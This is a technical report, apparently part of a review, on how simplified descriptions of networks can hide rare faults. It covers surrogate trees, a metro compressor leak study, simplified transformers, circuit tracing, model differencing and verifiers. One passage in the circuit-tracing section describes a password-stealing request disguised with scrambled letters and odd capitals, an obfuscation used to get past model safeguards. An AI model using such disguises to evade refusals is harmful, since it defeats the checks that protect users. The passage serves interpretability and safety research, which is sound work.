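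The limit is a cautious upper bound, so it can mislead anyone who treats it as an estimate. Suppose an old alarm is known to fail on 0.05% of readings, and a new one has passed 3,000 tests. An engineer who assigns the new alarm a failure rate of 0.1%, to be safe, will keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the expected rate afterwards is only 0.033%. Another common starting assumption gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns about treating the limit as an estimate and about how much the estimate depends on the starting assumption. It recommends using whatever is already known about the system.

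The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conditions in which the network will work. If a plant exceeds 95 degrees for one hour a year, and the pressure is between 6.0 and 6.2 for 2% of that hour, only 1 reading in 438,000 falls in the faulty region. The engineer would need about 1.3 million independent readings from normal operation to have a 95% chance of including one from that region. Consecutive readings would have to be even more numerous, because 3,000 readings taken one second apart cover only 50 minutes, during which the temperature may hardly change.

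### Other samples outvote the fault

A fault can disappear from the description even if the sample contains it. In the depth-limited alarm trees, the 10 silent readings shared a leaf with a larger number of alarms, so the program labelled the leaf "alarm".

Pruning can cause the same loss after a program has found the fault. In reduced error pruning, the program grows a tree on one set of samples and simplifies it using another. Working upwards from the leaves, it replaces a branch with a single leaf if this does not increase the number of errors on the second set. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) points out that the program always removes a branch that no sample in the second set reaches, which can eliminate rare special cases. Suppose the program grows the exact alarm tree from 10,000 readings and prunes it using 1,000 random ones. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000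 falls in the faulty region, in which case the program deletes the exception.

Pruning designed for noisy records can discard reliable evidence when the records are a network's outputs. It is usually defended on the grounds that a branch without support in the second set may reflect chance patterns in the first, which is reasonable when the records contain mistakes. But the alarm network always gives the same output for the same reading, so even one silent reading at LOW pressure is a fact about the network.

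Tree-fitting programs do badly on rare cases even when nobody limits the tree's depth. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) reports that, across 26 data sets, trees misclassified 41.4% of test examples from the rarer class but only 10.1% from the more common one. The rarer class had the higher error rate in every data set. One reason is that the leaves for that class tend to cover few training examples, and such leaves make more errors. According to *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015), errors concentrate in small groups even when the classes are equally common, but more strongly when they are not. These results concern agreement with true labels, but a tree fitted to a network's outputs has the same shortage of examples wherever an output is rare.

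### The categories are too wide

A deeper tree can separate the outvoted samples if the program can add thresholds, but not if someone has fixed the categories beforehand. Suppose a plant's manual divides pressure at 6 and 7, and temperature at 95. The faulty region lies within one cell, with pressures from 6 to 7 and temperatures above 95, and fills a fifth of it. The most common output in that cell is an alarm. With a million more samples, an engineer could measure the faulty share more precisely, but the description would still be "alarm". The engineer has to add a landmark at 6.2 or describe the cell as "alarm or silence" to reveal the fault.

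In the metro data, the rule quoted earlier labels reservoir pressure LOW if it is at most 7.98 bar. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023), the compressor starts working under load when the pressure falls below 8.2 bar, and a separate low-pressure signal comes on below 7 bar. LOW therefore covers both 7.9 bar, which the compressor may already be correcting, and 6.5 bar, which triggers the signal. Unless another rule adds a landmark near 7 bar, a reader cannot tell the two apart.

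### A rule for the fault costs more than it saves

Some programs search for the best possible set of rules, but their definition of "best" rewards brevity. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents a method that minimises

share of samples misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of one rule. The paper proves that no rule in an optimal list can apply to less than a share λ of the samples. The proof imagines deleting a rule from the list. The penalty falls by λ, while the share of errors rises by at most the share of samples to which the rule applied. If that share is smaller than λ, the shorter list has a better score, so the original list was not optimal.

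Suppose λ is 0.005 for the alarm network. The list "alarm if pressure is below 7, otherwise silence" has one rule and misclassifies 0.001 of the readings, so its score is 0.006. Adding the exception as a second rule removes the errors but raises the score to 0.010. The program would return the shorter list and a proof that no list has a lower score.

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, apply the same idea to trees, with λ as the penalty for each leaf. Each leaf of an optimal tree must classify at least a share λ of the samples correctly. In one example, they set λ to 0.005 and used records of 7,215 people to predict who would be arrested within two years of release. Each leaf therefore had to classify at least 37 people correctly, so a pattern that held for only 30 could not have its own leaf, however serious its consequences.

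The exact alarm tree has three more leaves than the two-leaf summary and lowers the error rate by only 0.001, so the program would choose it only if λ were below 0.00033. Collecting more readings would not change this threshold, because it depends on the share of readings in the faulty region.

### The metro compressor study

The study by Deé-Lukács and colleagues shows how much comparing a network with a simpler model can recover. They raised the weight of missed faults over ten rounds of fitting their decision tree, so a fault missed in every round would have ended up with about 577 times the weight of a normal sample. The table shows how the two models performed on the 303,390 test samples.

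| Network | Tree | Recorded truth | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | no fault | no fault | 292,282 |
| fault | fault | fault | 5,955 |
| no fault | fault | no fault | 3,736 |
| fault | fault | no fault | 1,279 |
| no fault | fault | fault | 90 |
| fault | no fault | no fault | 47 |
| fault | no fault | fault | 1 |
| no fault | no fault | fault | 0 |

The network misses 90 of the 6,046 faults, and all 90 are among the 3,874 samples on which the models disagree. Missed faults make up about 1 in 3,400 of all samples, but 1 in 43 of the disagreements. To have a 95% chance of finding a miss, someone would need to check about 10,100 random samples or about 130 random disagreements.

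This search is unnecessary in the study itself, because comparing the network's output with the recorded faults reveals all 90 misses. The saving matters when engineers have many unlabelled readings and checking each one is expensive. Even then, they would have to check thousands of the tree's false alarms to find every miss.

Comparing the models without the fault records would reveal a much smaller share of the network's false alarms than of its misses. The tree shares 1,279 of the network's 1,326 false alarms, so the comparison would expose only the other 47. The researchers fitted the tree to favour reporting faults, so it often shares the network's false alarms but seldom its misses.

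Some of the shared false alarms may not be mistakes. The fault records come from the operating company's failure reports, which give a start and end time for each leak. One report runs from 0:00 to 23:59, which suggests that someone entered the whole day instead of exact times. If another leak began before its reported start, both models could have correctly flagged samples that the records count as normal. Deé-Lukács and colleagues assume that the records are correct.

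### Were the test samples independent?

The metro measurements form one long series from February to August 2020, with readings about ten seconds apart. If the researchers drew their test samples at random from this series, nearly every test sample would have a close neighbour in the training data.

The test set was probably drawn at random. The data set has 1,516,948 rows, and the test set is one fifth of that, rounded up. The reports list four air leaks that lasted 87.5 hours in total, or about 31,500 readings. A random fifth of the data would contain about 6,300 of those, close to the 6,046 faults in the test set. The last fifth of the data by time could contain at most the final leak, which lasted 4.5 hours, or about 1,620 readings.

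When test samples are drawn at random, 96% of them have at least one immediate neighbour outside the test set. Deé-Lukács and colleagues thinned the network's training data, so fewer of these neighbours would have reached the network. But each leak lasted for hours, so both models would still have trained on other readings from the same leaks. The models' test scores therefore show how well they fill gaps in leaks they trained on, and are weak evidence of how they would handle a new leak.

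In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) class such dependence as a form of *leakage*, meaning that a model scores higher in testing because it uses information it will not have in real use. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields of research, affecting 294 papers.

The effect can be very large. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted an icebreaker's fuel use from about 3.88 million readings taken one second apart. The table gives the R² of two of their models.

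| Model | Random split | Split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 |

Both models combine many decision trees. Their negative scores on later readings mean they did worse than always predicting the average, while the researchers' simpler linear models improved. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault* (2025) found a smaller but still large effect in fault detection. Performance was 32.6% higher when the same bearings appeared in training and testing under different operating conditions than in a test without leakage.

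Neither study shows how far the metro results would fall. The dataset page recommends training on the first month and testing on the rest, but the first leak occurred in April, so a classifier trained that way would have no examples of a fault to learn from. A better test for this kind of network would hold out one whole leak for testing, train on the other three and repeat for each leak.

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence, because the data contain only four leaks. That is too few for the rule of three, but solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives an exact upper limit of 53% on the chance of missing another leak of the same kind. All four are air leaks, so the test would provide no evidence about oil leaks.

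### Would a tree fitted to the network show its misses?

Deé-Lukács and colleagues fitted their tree to the recorded faults, so the fitting favoured answers that differed from the network's at the 90 missed samples. A tree fitted to the network's outputs would, if it copied them perfectly, also report "no fault" for all 90, so comparing it with the network would reveal none of the misses. An engineer could find them only by reading the tree's rules and noticing a "no fault" leaf that covers dangerous conditions.

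A small, imperfect copy might disagree with the network at some misses. If a few misses lay among hundreds of samples that the network correctly called faults, the copy would fit the majority and report "fault" for the misses too. In the alarm example, a one-question tree is the same whether the engineer fits it to correct labels or to the network, and it disagrees with the network throughout the faulty region. But if the 90 metro misses lay at the edge of the faulty conditions, surrounded by normal samples, the copy would probably repeat them. The published counts are not enough to tell which would happen.

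In *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025) show how completely such a copy can depend on the network. They used another metro compressor dataset, which contains one air leak and one oil leak. Their network learned to reproduce normal sensor readings, and they treated large reconstruction errors as signs of a fault. Their program then sorted half-hour windows using only the network's output. It stored windows with a low failure score as normal. When the score rose far enough to signal a failure, the program labelled the recent suspicious windows as failures and fitted small trees that separated them perfectly from the normal ones.

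The resulting rules are very short. They assign a window to the air leak if its highest airflow exceeds 16.05 cubic metres per hour, and to the oil leak if it exceeds 16.18. The network detected both failures more than two hours before the train's low-pressure signal, without a false alarm, so the rules describe correct detections. But if the network had missed a third failure, the program would have stored those windows as normal and any new rules would have had to exclude them, so the missed failure would have appeared in the description as normal operation.

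### Weighing errors by their harm

Ordinary fidelity counts every disagreement equally, so a silent alarm in an emergency costs no more than an unnecessary alarm. Deé-Lukács and colleagues recommend that experts consider the consequences as well as the frequency of errors in each region. They also suggest tracing how a wrong output would affect the rest of the system, since a rare missed fault can be worse than a common but harmless error. A simple way to combine the two is

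expected harm = Σ (frequency of each error × harm it causes).

An engineer can apply the same principle to fidelity by giving each input a weight and dividing the weight of the matching inputs by the weight of all inputs. If each of the 10 missed emergencies in the alarm sample has a weight of 1,000 and every other reading has a weight of 1, the fidelity of "alarm if pressure is LOW" falls from 99.9% to 50%.

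Weights can also change which description the program produces. In the depth-3 alarm tree, the leaf that contains the faulty region has 40 alarms and 10 silences. If every silence counts ten times as much as an alarm, the silences outweigh the alarms by 100 to 40. The new description predicts silence at all pressures from 6 to 7 when the temperature is above 95. This makes the faulty region look five times as large as it is, and unweighted fidelity falls to 99.6%, but the description is much more useful for a safety check because it shows the engineer where to test. The engineer can choose the weights without knowing where the fault is, as long as they know that an unexpected silence is worse than an unexpected alarm.

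Giving the silences too much weight makes the description useless. If every silence counted 700 times as much as an alarm, the 10 silences at LOW pressure would outweigh the 6,990 alarms, and a one-question tree would describe the network as always silent. Weighting can help only if the sample contains readings from the faulty region.

In the metro study, which model is better depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. The tree misses 89 fewer faults than the network but raises 3,689 more false alarms. If we count only the harm from individual errors, the tree is better when a missed fault is more than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

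The harm of a missed reading also depends on whether the network misses the readings around it. If the network missed faults at the same rate throughout the record, it would have missed about 450 readings, or 75 minutes of leaks. Single misses scattered across four leaks would hardly matter, because the alarm would usually have sounded ten seconds earlier. Missing the first 75 minutes of one leak would be far more serious, because it would use up more than half of the two hours' warning that Jakobs and colleagues set as the target for taking a train out of service safely.

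## Do simplified descriptions of language models hold on unfamiliar inputs?

A description can match a network's behaviour on every input in a sample and still fail on others, because many different functions agree on any limited set of inputs. The problem is worse for language models because people can type anything into them, so any set of test sentences covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

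A simplified network can look either better or worse than the original. Suppose the alarm network bases its decision on two internal numbers, the pressure and a temperature signal that is 1 above 95 degrees and 0 otherwise. An engineer simplifies the network by keeping only the number that varies more. On evenly spread readings, the pressure accounts for 99.4% of the total variance, so the engineer drops the temperature signal. The simplified network then looks safer than the original, because it sounds the alarm in the faulty region, where the original stays silent. But if the original had used the temperature signal to avoid a mistake in hot conditions, the simplified network would make that mistake and look worse. The signal's variance is the same in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to predict either error.

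### Transformers that match brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for such errors in small transformers. They trained the networks on 200,000 sentences made of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep, and tested whether the networks could predict closing brackets.

To predict the type of a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that has no partner yet. It can keep track of the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In the sequence ( [ ] { } the depth is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The final depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so if a closing bracket comes next, it must be round too.

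The trained networks had two layers and seemed to use roughly this method. The first layer worked out the depth, and the second attended to the most recent unmatched bracket. In an attention layer, each position in the sentence has a list of numbers called a *key* and another called a *query*, and it gives most weight to the positions whose keys best match its query. Here each list had 32 numbers. The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways:

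- *Projection* keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most.
- *Clustering* replaces each key and query with the centre of a group of similar ones.
- *One-hot attention* gives all the weight to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the projection and the clusters to 1,000 training sentences, while one-hot attention needs no fitting. They then compared each simplified network with the original on three kinds of test sentence.

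| | Bracket patterns seen in training | New patterns | Deeper nesting than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | 100% | nearly 100% | about 75% |
| Match after projection or clustering | close | worse | worse |
| Match after one-hot attention | close | close | worse |

Four of the 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original network's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version's predictions differed considerably. Someone who studied only the simplified network would conclude that the original had not learned the general rule.

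On deeply nested sentences, the original network sometimes gives the most weight to the correct bracket but gives other brackets enough weight to cause a mistake. One-hot attention removes the weight on those other brackets, so the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original and overstated the original's accuracy.

The errors on new patterns suggest that projection and clustering preserve the difference between odd and even depths but blur the exact depth. One of the strongest directions in the keys and queries separates odd depths from even ones, and on new patterns the simplified networks tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. Such rough information about depth may be enough in a short sentence, which has few other brackets to confuse with the right one. In the test on deeper nesting, an eight-dimensional version also failed in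 some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

### Failures on ordinary sentences

The sentences with familiar patterns were unusually short. None had more than 30 symbols, because longer patterns almost never repeat. Even 30 symbols, or 15 pairs of brackets, can form about 9.7 million patterns.

The researchers also tested new sentences generated in the same way as the training sentences. Almost all of these new sentences had new patterns, and the results nearly matched those for long sentences with new patterns, so the projection failed on ordinary new sentences as well as unusual ones. A test that used only familiar patterns would have missed this.

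Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible causes of these failures. The sentences used to fit the simplified description may lack a feature that matters elsewhere, such as nesting more than 10 levels deep. Or they may contain the feature, but it accounts for so little of the variance that the projection drops it. Missing data could explain the failures on deeper nesting, and adding deeply nested sentences to the fitting sample might reduce them. But it is unlikely to explain the failures on ordinary new sentences, because the 1,000 fitting sentences came from the same source.

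### Predicting computer code

The researchers repeated the test with larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these on 202,395 Java functions, then tested them on new Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each transformer had 16 attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own keys and queries. The researchers simplified one head at a time by projection.

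The simplified networks matched the originals less often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words. In the most extreme case, when the researchers kept 16 of one head's 64 dimensions, the simplified network's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

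The researchers suggest that descriptions do worst on tasks where the network must use one particular item precisely. To copy a variable's name, for example, it has to find the right earlier word. It can predict a space from many nearby clues, so losing some detail in one head matters less. This may also explain why they found no gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. In code that people write, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next.

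These figures cover only characters that the original predicted correctly. The simplified networks matched the original less often when it was wrong, probably because networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small change can lead to a different answer. This is a serious weakness for a safety check, because the engineer most wants a description to reproduce the original's mistakes.

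Simplified descriptions still work on some unfamiliar inputs. In another test, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. The simplified versions matched the originals as well as usual on new combinations with the verb "jump", which appeared in the training data only as an isolated word. Earlier research had found that networks that do well on this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a description fitted to those verbs would also fit "jump". The match was slightly but consistently worse on instructions with longer outputs than those in training.

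All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying many parts together could cause larger failures.

### Replacing most of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) simplified much more of a network at once. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer usually has a block of neurons that processes each *token* (a word or part of a word) separately. The researchers trained a *replacement model* that uses millions of *features* to imitate the outputs of these blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as text inside an acronym.

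They built replacement models for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The table gives the figures for the largest replacement model built for each. Reconstruction error measures how far the features' combined output is from the original blocks' output.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
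| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. It kept the original attention, so the mismatches came only from replacing the neuron blocks. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered the score. The test also excluded the original's errors, so it did not measure how often the replacement reproduces them.

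To study a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention fixed and add back whatever the features miss at each step. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. They then graph how the prompt's tokens and the active features affect one another and the output. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39% to error nodes.

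A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the parts with the least influence. Their completeness score falls as error nodes and deleted nodes account for more of the calculation.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched a variety of language models for the part of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small part can still be enough to reproduce a model's most likely outputs. But a model can produce a harmful reply that is far from its most likely one, and a match on the most likely words is not evidence about such replies.

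### A disguised request

Ameisen and colleagues give one example of an unusual prompt. A user asked for a program that steals passwords but disguised the request with scrambled letters and odd capitals, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They attribute this to how different the prompt was from typical text. A single example cannot show how often tracing fails this way, but people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts like this.

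The researchers also warn that a replacement model with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function and make large errors on unfamiliar inputs. To reduce this risk, they trained it on a wide range of text. They also tested it with interventions similar to those used to test causal abstraction. When they changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew from layer to layer.

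The graphs also do not show why the model attends to one word rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because of a feature active on words after "(B)", but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

### Rules for attention

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to use rules to describe attention in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They broke each attention head's output into features and looked for pairs of words that activate each feature. For example, one feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".

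The researchers found these rules partly from the weights. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the later word attends to the earlier one, and whether attending to the earlier word raises or lowers the feature. They report that about 100 rules describe a majority of the features well, but that the rules work less well in higher layers. They give their results as precision and recall curves, so there is no single figure for the share left unexplained.

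The rules don't cover cases where another word switches a feature off. One feature seems to mark the end of web addresses, because it is active when "com" follows "://". If the word "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature becomes less active. This is an exception to the rule "active at the end of web addresses", much like the alarm network's faulty region. Someone who looked only at texts that strongly activate the feature would probably not notice it.

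Exceptions to these word-pair rules are common. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a feature's word pair also contained a word that weakened the feature. To confirm the effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the weakening word to the start of a text, and the feature grew weaker with each copy. The researchers do not settle how many features have such an exception. The paper's abstract says more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, while its results section says a majority of the features with word-pair rules.

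The main test did not cover rare or unfamiliar inputs. The researchers used text from the training data and considered only features that were active in at least 100 of 50,000 sequences. They tested the rules for each feature on equal numbers of texts where it was most active and texts where it was inactive. The test therefore left out weak activity and included a much smaller share of inactive texts than normal use does.

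Testing rules on equal numbers of active and inactive cases can make them look far more precise than they are on ordinary text. Suppose a set of rules detects 90% of a feature's active cases but also wrongly predicts activity in 5% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, about 95% of its positive predictions are correct. If the feature is active in only 1 of every 1,000 places in ordinary text, fewer than 2% of its positive predictions there are correct.

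### Descriptions in words

Researchers can describe a feature with a short phrase, such as "ends of web addresses". To score the description, they can give it to a person or another language model, ask where the feature will be active in new text, and compare the predictions with where it is active.

Like fidelity, this score can stay high when the description omits a rare exception, such as web addresses that contain "twitter". Friedman and colleagues note that descriptions based on examples are subjective and can be illusory if the examples are not diverse enough.

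Simple addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can check a description on every input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several features when working only from example texts. One feature, for instance, responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but they had labelled it as responding to any sum ending in 5. The wrong label covers 1,000 of the sums, only 200 of which add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

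Labels can also be too broad. Many features seemed to make the model say a particular word, so the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so anyone using the label "say 'during'" to predict when a feature would be active would have been wrong at least once. Features also became narrower as the replacement model grew. A larger replacement model matches the original more closely, but its features are harder to sum up in a phrase.

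*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate the interpretation of such graphs. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It does not claim that the method would work unchanged on long chains of reasoning, larger models or prompts meant to trick the model.

### When the mechanism depends on the prompt

Even an accurate description of how a model handles one prompt may not apply to a similar one. In one standard test, a model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how three models answered many versions of this task. No single mechanism accounted for all the versions, and the mechanism changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. The study traced only prompts that the models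 answered correctly.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes assessing a model by measuring how consistently it uses the same mechanism across inputs. This measurement could also help an engineer decide how far to trust a description of the model. If the mechanism already varies among familiar prompts, a description based on a few of them is unlikely to hold for unfamiliar ones.

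Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that two *sparse autoencoders*, a common tool for finding features, can learn different features if they start from different random values. They see this as a limit on using such tools as stand-ins for the full model. They also argue that researchers should test a theory's predictions in situations nobody has examined yet, which is a stricter test than matching more text of the same kind.

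### Language models built to be interpretable

Engineers can instead build the description into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, the model's calculation passes through a layer of more than 33,000 concepts that people can name. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, so anyone can see how much each concept added. An "unknown" part of the layer carries whatever the named concepts don't cover.

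Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard tests. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so some of the gap may be unrelated to interpretability. For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer lowers performance slightly, by an amount that does not grow with scale. Preparing the training data also takes extra work, as the researchers had to build a system to label the concepts in more than a trillion tokens of text.

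The exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, and the sum does not explain that computation. MonoNet has a similar limit, since its guarantee applies only from an inner layer onward.

People can test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by removing words from the input. Text with missing words is unfamiliar to most language models, so their output may be poor evidence of how they normally use those words. This is less of a problem for Steerling-8B, which filled in hidden words throughout its training.

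The sum stays exact on any input, unlike a description fitted to samples. The names of the concepts are less certain. The model learned the concepts from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so a concept could become active for a different reason on text unlike any of these. Behaviour that none of the names fits would have to pass through the unknown part, where the sum shows how large its effect is but not what it means.

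## How can the errors a description hides be found?

An engineer can look for what a description leaves out by running it and the network on the same inputs and examining those where their outputs differ. For the metro network, this comparison produced a list of 3,874 samples. A short rule for when the outputs differ would be easier to use than this list.

### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

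*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) presents DeltaXplainer, a method that labels each sample by whether two models agree and fits a decision tree to those labels. It keeps only the leaves that predict disagreement and turns each into a rule.

Suppose an engineer uses a decision tree to compare the alarm network with "alarm if pressure is LOW" on 10,000 evenly spread readings. The 10 readings in the faulty region are labelled "disagree". A program that uses the Gini index would split at temperature 95, then at pressure 6.0, then at pressure 6.2, and return the rule "pressure from 6.0 to 6.2 and temperature above 95". If the engineer allowed only two splits, the 10 disagreements would share a leaf with 190 agreements, so the program would return no rule.

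A rule of this kind gives the place of a disagreement but nothing about how either model behaves nearby. Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, therefore build a *joint surrogate tree*, which describes both models at once and shares questions between them for as long as possible. The program works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same samples, so that every sample has two labels.
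2. At each branch, find the question that best separates the first model's labels and the question that best separates the second model's.
3. If either question would separate its model's labels perfectly, create a branching node. Below it, each model has its own tree.
4. Otherwise, choose the single question that works best for both models together, and let them share it.
5. Stop when every group has one label or the tree reaches its depth limit.

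Step 3 is a simplified version of a more general condition,

imp₁ + imp₂ ≤ α × imp₁₂.

Here imp₁ and imp₂ measure how mixed each model's labels remain after the best question for that model, and imp₁₂ is the total for both models after the best shared question. Separate questions never leave the labels more mixed in total than a shared one, so with α = 1 the models get separate questions immediately. With a smaller α, they share questions for longer.

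To find the differences, the program looks below a branching node and pairs a leaf from one model's tree with a leaf from the other's that gives a different output. If some input could reach both leaves, their combined conditions form a *difference rule*.

The joint tree for the alarm network and its summary divides at the top into one half for each, because "pressure below 7" separates the summary's outputs perfectly. The network's half is the ordinary alarm tree, which isolates the faulty region with its fourth question. At the depth limit of six that Haldar and colleagues used, the program would return one difference rule, describing the faulty region, but at a limit of three it would return none. If no sample fell in the region, the program would miss it at any depth limit.

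### How many differences the rules find

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 data sets with two pairs of models each. Joint trees needed 21 difference rules on average, while two separately fitted trees needed 337. However, the joint trees had lower *recall*, the share of true disagreements that the rules cover. The table shows three of the comparisons that involved a neural network.

| Data set | Network compared with | Inputs on which they differ | Recall, separate trees | Recall, joint tree | Rules, separate / joint |
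|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gradient boosting | 20% | 88% | 88% | 70 / 18 |
| Magic | decision tree | 11% | 36% | 17% | 283 / 11 |
| Waveform | random forest | 11% | 32% | 2% | 725 / 9 |

On the waveform data, only 10% of the inputs that the joint tree flagged were real disagreements, so an engineer could have done as well by picking inputs at random. The researchers also compared the joint tree with a direct tree like DeltaXplainer's. The joint tree had a much better average score, but the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

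They also offer a refinement step, which splits mixed leaves further wherever the tree predicts a difference. It raised precision, the share of flagged inputs that are real disagreements, by 11% on average and lowered recall by 15%. Since the step works only inside regions the tree flagged, it cannot find a region of disagreement that the tree missed.

The method does better with broad differences. In an advertising example, developers had adjusted a model because it predicted too many purchases by people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that the adjusted model predicted purchases by people in this group who were under 25 or over 34, while the old model had predicted none. *What Changed?*, an earlier paper on the same problem by Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, points out that an updated model can change for some segments while its overall accuracy stays the same.

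Comparison takes little effort and works on a network of any size, because the engineer only has to run both models. But the inputs need names that people understand. Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem, since a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Comparison also misses any error that both models share.

### Proving the output for a whole region

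A *verifier* is a program that uses the network's weights to try to prove that a statement holds for every input in a region, including those nobody has sampled. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a verifier to find regions in which a network always gives the same output. They call a ReLU neuron "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Their example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One neuron in the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₁ + x₂. Suppose the first is on and the second is off. Then:

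- The inputs must satisfy x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which describes a wedge on the chart.
- The two neurons in the next layer receive 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂) and −0.5 × (x₁ − x₂), so the first of these is on and the second is off.
- The score for class 1 is 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and the score for class 2 is the same number with a minus sign.

The network therefore chooses class 1 everywhere in the wedge, and two on/off conditions are enough to prove it.

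To find such a region in a larger network, the program starts from one input and records which neurons are on. It then drops neurons from the list, beginning with the last layer, as long as the verifier can still prove the output. This takes at most one call to the verifier per layer, plus one per neuron in the widest layer.

The resulting regions have straight edges but often contain very few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for on/off patterns within a single inner layer, which can each cover many separate regions. They find these patterns by fitting a decision tree to the neurons' states, then use the verifier to try to prove each one. If a proof fails, they add more neurons to the pattern and try again. They discard the pattern after two failed attempts to strengthen it.

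If an engineer applied this method to the alarm network, no region with a proof of "alarm" could include a reading from the faulty pocket. If the program had no sample from the pocket, it would not produce a region for the silences either. The chart would then leave the pocket uncovered, which is better than labelling it wrongly, provided that someone checks the uncovered areas.

### Splitting a category only where a proof fails

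When a verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer learns which category is too wide. *Refinement by counterexample* splits that category and leaves the others unchanged. The L* method for state machines works similarly, but it has no proof to establish when it can stop.

Suppose the engineer starts with the claim that every LOW reading produces an alarm. The plant manual already has divisions at pressure 6 and temperature 95, so the engineer uses those first and then halves each box where the claim fails.

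| Pressure | Temperature | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| below 7 | any | fails, for example at pressure 6.1 and 97 degrees |
| below 6 | any | alarm proved |
| 6 to 7 | up to 95 | alarm proved |
| 6 to 7 | above 95 | fails |
| 6.5 to 7 | above 95 | alarm proved |
| 6 to 6.5 | above 95 | fails |
| 6.25 to 6.5 | above 95 | alarm proved |
| 6 to 6.25 | above 95 | fails |
| 6 to 6.125 | above 95 | silence proved |
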